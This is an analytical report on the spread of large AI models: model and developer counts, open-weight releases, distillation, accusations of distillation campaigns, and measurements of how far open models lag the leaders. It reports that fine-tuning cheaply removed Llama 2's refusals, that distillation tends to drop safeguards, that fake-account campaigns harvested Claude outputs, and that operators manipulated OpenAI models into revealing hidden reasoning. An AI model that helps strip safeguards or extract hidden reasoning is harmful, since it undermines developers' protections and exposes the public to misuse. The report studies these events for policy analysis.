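The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so reaching the 2023 scale required extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for most recent progress. In the year before Ho's review, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than larger scale does. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that small developers can gain a lot from good data. The case that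 gains depend on size is therefore fairly strong for the move to transformers but weak for the years since 2023, when most followers entered the field.

### How many models there are

Falling costs and rising budgets have produced many more large models. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The count includes image, video and game-playing systems, but 69 of the 81 confirmed models were language models.

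| Date | Threshold | Confirmed or likely | Possible others |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10²³ FLOP | 81 | 86 |
| May 2025 | 10²³ FLOP | at least 324 | |
| June 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 22 |

Companies working without universities or governments built 71 of the 81 models. Developers in the United States built 43, those in China 19 and those in Britain 6. Another ten each came from a single country outside those three, so at most 13 countries had produced a model alone. Rahman and colleagues count 18 countries, which must include partners in joint projects.

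Rahman and colleagues say in their summary that 11 models exceeded the threshold in 2020, but in the main text they count only two, Google's chatbot Meena and GPT-3. Two is almost certainly right. Of their 81 models, two are from 2017, 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023, which leaves 16 for 2020, 2021 and early 2024 together. If 11 were from 2020, only five would remain for 2021 and early 2024, yet Cottier's list has seven from 2021 alone. Eleven may be the running total at the end of 2021, since two models from 2017, two from 2020 and seven from 2021 add up to 11.

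The number of models above the threshold may have roughly doubled between April 2024 and May 2025, and the apparent fourfold rise is also misleading. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 324 models "likely" to be above the threshold, so it may be fairer to compare that figure with all 167 confirmed and possible models from the year before. Some of the increase may also come from better searching.

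The totals leave out several kinds of model. Companies keep some models secret and announce others long after training them. Epoch AI searched in 15 languages besides English, but smaller models still attract less attention. Only 156 of the 324 models met its test for being notable, so projections that use only notable models will miss many that are far behind the leaders.

Undisclosed compute distorts the apparent share of downloadable models as well as the total count. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 was on the list of possible models because the company had published too little detail. Developers that release weights usually also publish a model's size and training data, so the downloadable share of confirmed models, 38 of 81, is probably higher than the true share. For the 10²⁵ list, Epoch AI estimated some closed models' compute from their test scores. These estimates are off by a factor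 of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103–306). Their forecast matters mainly for laws that use this lower threshold.

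### How many developers there are

The ability to train large models has spread less widely than the number of models suggests, because successful developers build many. Twelve developers built the 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them.

In 2022 Cottier forecast that about 20 more developers would have a GPT-3-like model by August 2024, or about 100 if a shortage of skilled people were no barrier. Epoch AI's figures do not settle the exact number, but they give a range. At least ten newcomers had trained a model above 10²³ FLOP by then:

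- Anthropic, Inflection and xAI in the United States
- Alibaba, Baichuan, DeepSeek and Huawei in China
- Mistral in France
- Aramco in Saudi Arabia
- the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which built Falcon-180B

An upper limit can be estimated from the 81 confirmed models of April 2024. Removing Cottier's 13, the two from 2017, Meena, and the 11 downloadable models of this size that Meta released after OPT-175B leaves 54. Even if a different newcomer had built each of these, the total number of developers would be far short of 100. The 86 possible models and those released between April and August could raise the total, but some of them came from developers already counted, such as Anthropic and Alibaba.

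Cottier's forecast of 20 therefore looks reasonable, and 100 was probably too high. This fits the view that skill remained a barrier, though a shortage of money or chips would have had the same effect. A strict test would also have to exclude mixture-of-experts models, as Cottier's definition does, but several newcomers do not disclose whether their models are of that type.

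## Published weights, leaked weights and training on another model's outputs

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had found only 324 large models of any kind. Many of the 200,000 are altered copies of a few originals. Their makers started from someone else's published weights and so skipped pretraining, the most expensive stage. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Much of the cheap progress since 2023 has come from combining distillation with the use of published weights.

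### From LLaMA to Ergo

Meta had shared OPT-175B with researchers on request, and in February 2023 it did the same with LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU. A week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. This shrank the smallest LLaMA from 13 gigabytes to about 4, and people began running it on laptops.

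Meta reported in its paper that training that smallest model took 82,432 A100-hours, which would cost about $240,000 at the price Cottier used for OPT-175B. Anyone who found the link could download the trained model for free. Meta had relied on every approved researcher to keep the file private, so a single breach was enough to make it public.

Meta opened its next models to nearly everyone, and other developers followed.

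| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | up to 65 billion | Researchers only, on request |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | up to 70 billion | Commercial use, but the largest companies need permission |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral | 7 billion | Almost any use |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | up to 405 billion | As Llama 2, but users may train other models on its outputs |
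| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Almost any use, including distillation |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | up to 235 billion | Almost any use |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Almost any use, but very large products must credit it |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | up to 355 billion | Almost any use |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | up to 117 billion | Almost any use |

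Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta and took their knowledge with them. gpt-oss was the first language model since GPT-2 whose weights OpenAI published. In October 2026 Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4, and on 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models.

### Why companies give models away

Companies that publish weights usually earn their money from something other than selling access to models. Nvidia sells chips, and Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing power, so all three gain when more people run models. Meta sells advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had on Apple's phones.

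In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason for publishing. He thought that secrecy would protect a lead only for a while, that the company's lasting advantage was its team, and that publishing helped to attract good people. Chinese developers have another reason to publish, because many foreign customers will not send data to a server in China but may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines.

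Publishing weights also suits a company that is behind. Few customers will pay for a closed model that is slightly worse than a rival's, but a free one can still become the model that others build on. Even OpenAI felt this pressure. Days after R1 came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and it released gpt-oss six months later. By then the US government was encouraging American developers to publish weights, partly to keep the rest of the world from depending on Chinese models.

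A developer that published one model for these reasons may still withhold its next or raise its prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek multiplied the price of output from its hosted service by 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase by an open-weight developer. But other companies can host the same weights and charge less, so publication limits how far a developer can raise its prices.

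### What a download passes on

People who download a model can run it, fine-tune it, compress it and study its internals, but they do not get the means to make another. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. A company that builds on Qwen can alter the current version as it likes, but it depends on Alibaba for the next one.

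Not everyone can run the models they download. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. On the benchmark index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader, and the best one that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. Hobbyists therefore get much less from a big release than a company with a data centre does.

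Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards as easily as it can add skills. After pretraining, developers use comparatively little data to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI, removed most of these refusals from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200 while keeping its general abilities. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken safeguards when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

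Licences are a weak substitute for control over access. Meta's terms ruled out military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. A developer that finds a serious fault in a hosted model can fix it for every user or suspend the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch.

Özcan and colleagues had seen no catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but argued that this was poor evidence about more capable ones. More capable open-weight models have since been released. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that one of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (reported in Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Nobody can cut off access to a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server, as Anthropic can with Mythos by closing a user's account.

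### Who uses the Chinese models

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 16% for American developers' models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one automated system can download the same file thousands of times and a company that serves millions of people may download it once.

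Traffic figures reflect actual use more closely. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten busiest models by volume of text in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. DeepSeek overtook Google that month as the developer receiving the most requests, after Google led for 51 weeks. These figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all use, because OpenRouter's customers can compare prices and switch easily, whereas most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini go straight to OpenAI or Google and don't appear in its data.

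The firms that host open models have also grown quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, one of the larger ones, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. They compare this with OpenAI's interface for developers, which handled half as much at the end of March, but the figures are five months apart in a fast-growing market. They also argue that almost nobody did valuable work with R1, and that this changed in mid-2026, when GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding tasks that companies had been paying Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, but the timing matches OpenRouter's figures.

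Large companies use the Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach the public. Developers complained most often about the cost of computing (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), and only 17% said that the models performed too poorly. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but these results are not especially favourable to it. The survey does not separate Chinese models from the rest.

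### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the one in training is the student. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as programming problems. It can write a few by hand and have a model produce thousands of variations.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers. For programming it can run the code, and for mathematics it can compare the final number with a known solution.
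4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the student now tries to predict the teacher's answer, token by token, given the prompt.
5. It tests the student, finds what it still does badly and collects more prompts of that kind.

A company that owns both the teacher and the student model can train the student more effectively, because it can see the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "car" 60% and "vehicle" 30%, the student can learn both numbers, whereas an outsider sees only the word the teacher produced. Google trained its smaller Gemma 2 models this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, describes the method as a cheap and efficient way to move skills into smaller models.

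The teacher can also grade the student's own answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce the kinds of answer that were graded highly. This way, the student can learn what a good answer is without copying the teacher's words.

None of this passes on the teacher's weights or its training data. The student learns only from the prompts its developer sent, so a distilled programming model may have learned nothing from its teacher about medicine. Refusals are an obvious thing to discard in the third step, so the student often lacks safeguards unless its developer adds them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists this loss of safeguards among its main complaints about unauthorised distillation.

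### From copied style to copied reasoning

In March 2023, Stanford's Alpaca showed how cheaply one model could be trained on another's outputs. The researchers used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to expand 175 human-written example tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight A100s. This cost under $100 and took about a three-thousandth of the GPU-hours Meta had used to train the underlying model. In a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89.

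That near-tie was misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) fine-tuned a series of models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and problem-solving that the copied answers did not cover, the imitations barely improved and sometimes got worse. On Natural Questions, the factual test on which GPT-3 had struggled, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before it was fine-tuned on general ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterwards, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

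The student models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the crowd workers had trouble noticing the factual errors in them. Distillation did work in the same experiment when the training data was made specifically for factual questions, raising the model's score from 20 to 27. Starting with a larger model also helped more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a follower would do better to improve its base model than to copy more conversations.

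Reasoning models changed how much a model could learn from another model's outputs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning. DeepSeek showed all of R1's reasoning and let anyone train on it. A model can learn much more from a full reasoning trace than from the answer alone, because the trace includes attempts, checks and corrections that the model can learn to make on new problems.

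DeepSeek measured the effect on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model scored 47% on the 2024 exam after reinforcement learning, and 73% when it was instead fine-tuned on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) used only 1,000 examples, with reasoning from a Google model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 GPUs, a similar Qwen model improved from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 30.

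A thousand examples are enough because Alibaba had already trained Qwen on enormous amounts of text. The examples bring out mathematical abilities that the model mostly had already, rather than teaching it mathematics. Contest problems also suit this approach unusually well because they have definite answers and need few outside facts. DeepSeek warned that going beyond the best existing models would probably still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

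### The accusations

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no figures. DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on recent web text picks up some of its rivals' output this way, and terms of service cannot prevent it.

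In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and according to the company, the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account as Anthropic closed it. It said one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

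In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists the larger numbers that Anthropic reported in September. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days in each period.

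| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | April to June | nearly 29 million | |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
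| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |

The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so either most of the traffic came after the letter or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The number of exchanges is also an uneven measure, because one programming task can take a hundred exchanges while a factual question takes one.

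The US government took the developers' side. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and claimed that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy" (quoted in CyberScoop). According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also said that DeepSeek's claim to have needed very little computing was false because it had used distillation.

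Three weeks later, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning behind its models' answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, and did not break the company's encryption or get into its stored conversations. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

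### The replies, and what the evidence can show

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models. It objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, and Tian's argument isn't about either. A more awkward reply, common since January 2025, is that American developers trained their own models on the work of millions of writers without asking them.

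Some American companies objected as well. Caixin Global reports that in July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal research method with unauthorised access to data. In August Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training. Most of the signatories sell chips, servers or hosting, and would lose business if governments restricted open models. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest, because cheap Chinese models take their customers. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips.

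Anthropic's evidence that the traffic came from these companies is fairly strong for a private investigation. Anthropic matched internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, in some cases tracing requests to named researchers, and other companies had seen the same operators on their own systems. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But outsiders cannot check the underlying records. A trial would have let both sides examine the evidence, but a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that the American companies preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

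Even complete records of the traffic would show only what a company asked and what Claude answered, not which answers the company trained on or how much they helped. Some of the requests may have been for testing or for engineers' everyday programming. To distinguish these from requests made to collect training data, Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill, which is a sensible method. In October it said that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes, but that figure applies to its new safeguards, not to its counts of earlier traffic.

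The claim about DeepSeek's computing is weaker. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, the base model that it turned into R1. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the reported GPU-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations a second per GPU, a believable third of the chip's usual peak speed. If DeepSeek used distillation, its figure could still be correct, but it would leave out the computing that an American company had used to train the teacher model. DeepSeek had already said that the figure excluded earlier experiments.

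### How much of the progress distillation explains

Distillation cannot have supplied much of the pretraining data. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, which is high for short requests and low for long reasoning, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many. The large Chinese developers needed their own data, chips and engineers for pretraining, and they have published methods that other developers now use.

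Training on another model's outputs could explain much of what a follower's model learns after pretraining. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to transform a Qwen model, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times that number. The campaigns Anthropic described in February concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning, which developers mostly teach after pretraining. The same skills brought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 their customers. By copying the teacher's solutions, a follower can avoid much of the trial and error that went into finding them.

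*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2023 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, forbade the company's researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is right, distillation saves time, but a Chinese company can build strong models without it. This is weak evidence, because ByteDance is only one company and has far more money than Moonshot or Zhipu.

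OpenAI traced the extraction campaign back to the first week of July 2026. Kimi K3 was already public that month, so the extracted reasoning can have contributed very little to it, though it might have gone into a later model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Hours earlier, the White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If both accusations are true, it is even harder to say how much of K3 came from distillation.

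Chinese developers also behave as though computing power still limits them. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and that a Chinese technology blogger said V4 handles only text because of shortages of computing power and cash. A company that could get most of its progress from Claude's answers would have had less reason to delay a release over pretraining hardware, even if, as Anthropic argues, large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips and a shortage would slow it too.

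Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that fits this evidence better than the agencies' word "core" does. A leading laboratory finds a new method, then other laboratories work out what it did and rebuild it. Distillation shortens the time they need, though by how much is still unknown.

The performance of the next Chinese models may be better evidence of how much their developers depended on Claude's outputs. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, and the reasoning they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. If Claude's outputs were as important as the agencies believe, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind. The test is imperfect because distillers can turn to other companies' models and still have the data they collected before October.

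## Measuring how far followers trail the leaders

Researchers usually check whether Chinese developers are falling further behind by measuring their lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Recent estimates for the best open-weight models range from two to seven months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag.

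### Counting the days

A follower's lag is the number of days between its release and the day a leading public model first scored at least as high as the follower did at release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag for major open-weight releases since May 2024. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and its Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

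| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| First leading model to score as high | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| Weights published | 4 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 177 days |

The last two rows differ because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 29 days further behind in the 29 days after its release, although the model had not changed. Its lag depends only on when a leading model first reached 337, so it is not affected by Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index on 3 December with 368.

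The lag therefore rises steadily between big releases and drops at each one, so the lag at release understates the average. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. If Moonshot published its weights at the end of July, as announced, and no other open model passed it on this index, the lag had grown to about 190 days by early November, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days. The average lag over those three months would then be nearly five months.

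The gap reached another low with Llama 3.1, which Raschka puts 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Three months earlier, Mistral had released Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model that scored 121 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The original GPT-4, by then 13 months old, scored 126.

### Other ways of measuring it

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI used it to calculate how far the best available open-weight model lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months.

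That figure depends on a generous rule for catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, but it would still count as having caught up if it scored higher in one sample in 20. Under this rule, noisier scores make the measured lag shorter.

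If an open model must score higher outright, which is close to Raschka's rule, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7–11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so six months looks like the better estimate.

Mozilla used results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these task lengths and found open models 4.4 months behind. In its fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the ratio between the two kinds of model is

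2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of about 7 hours. Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can complete is doubling faster than for closed models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely because their developers learn so much from the leaders, and Mozilla describes the fit as simplified.

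In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag in hacking ability with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

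The other kind of test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the model had to break into and cross in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag. In tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

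By December the gap had "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model from June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, based on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index.

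| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December 2026 |
| General index, Epoch AI | Best each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | Trend for open models | 4.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, AISI | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
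| New simulated networks, AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |
| Cybersecurity index, Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Errors that make the lag look too short

The table shows Kimi K3.1 Pro two months behind on a general index at release and five months behind at hacking. Part of the difference comes from the choice of test, since a general index averages over many skills and strong results in one can hide weak results in another.

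Mozilla's comparisons show that the gap between followers and leaders varies by task. Kimi K3 entered a ranking for building websites in first place, and on a test of command-line work it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's best model. But on professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. The gap would therefore seem much larger to a company using DeepSeek to search long contracts than to a web designer using Kimi. The models' developers ran most of these tests themselves.

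Another error comes from developers training their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which developers cannot practise on, and suspects that such training is the reason. *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's own test, which involves assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The result fits that explanation, but open models may simply be worse with pictures.

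Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark suits a particular era, because its designers make it just hard enough to separate the models of the day. Developers then work on it until nearly everyone scores close to the maximum. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), and use different tests for each. An old test doesn't measure what the leaders have learned to do since, so a follower can match them on it while remaining far behind on newer tasks. Good replacements are hard to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR is finding the skills used in AI research harder to measure.

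The most awkward error comes from models that the public cannot use. Raschka and Epoch AI can only score models with public results, while developers may use a stronger one internally for months. Allowing for this gives

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If a leader waits four months and a follower one, a public lag of three months hides a true lag of six. These delays can be long: probably about seven months for GPT-3 and a year for Gopher.

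Partial releases also make the gap harder to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, but offered it only to selected organisations that defend software. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model with similarly strong abilities arrived five months later. The gap would be shorter if measured from when ordinary customers could buy such a model, and longer if measured from when Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview.

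### Errors that make it look too long

Testers may fail to get an open model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI also gave each model the same number of tokens, although the price per token differed widely. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, the weaker model, for every one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help if success is partly luck, but not if the weaker model always gets stuck at the same step.

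These estimates leave out followers that keep their weights private, which is a larger problem for studying diffusion. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, level with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 was then less than eight weeks old. Several American companies are within weeks of one another, so a leader's strongest rivals match its results well before anyone can download a comparable model.

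An accurate lag in months can also mislead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's estimate of a four-month lag, because AISI compared GLM-5.2 with a model from February. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat them. In AISI's December results, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released after those two.

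### From two years to a few months

In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss large language models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants thought a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results.

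The guess was right for DeepMind, which finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3, but much too short for researchers who had to wait for published weights. They got OPT-175B, which was probably weaker than GPT-3, after 23 months, and LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on most tests, after 33 months.

The wait for a downloadable equivalent has therefore fallen from two or three years to between two and seven months. Most of the fall came early. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged only three months from January 2023 to October 2025, though it used the same generous rule as for its later four-month figure.

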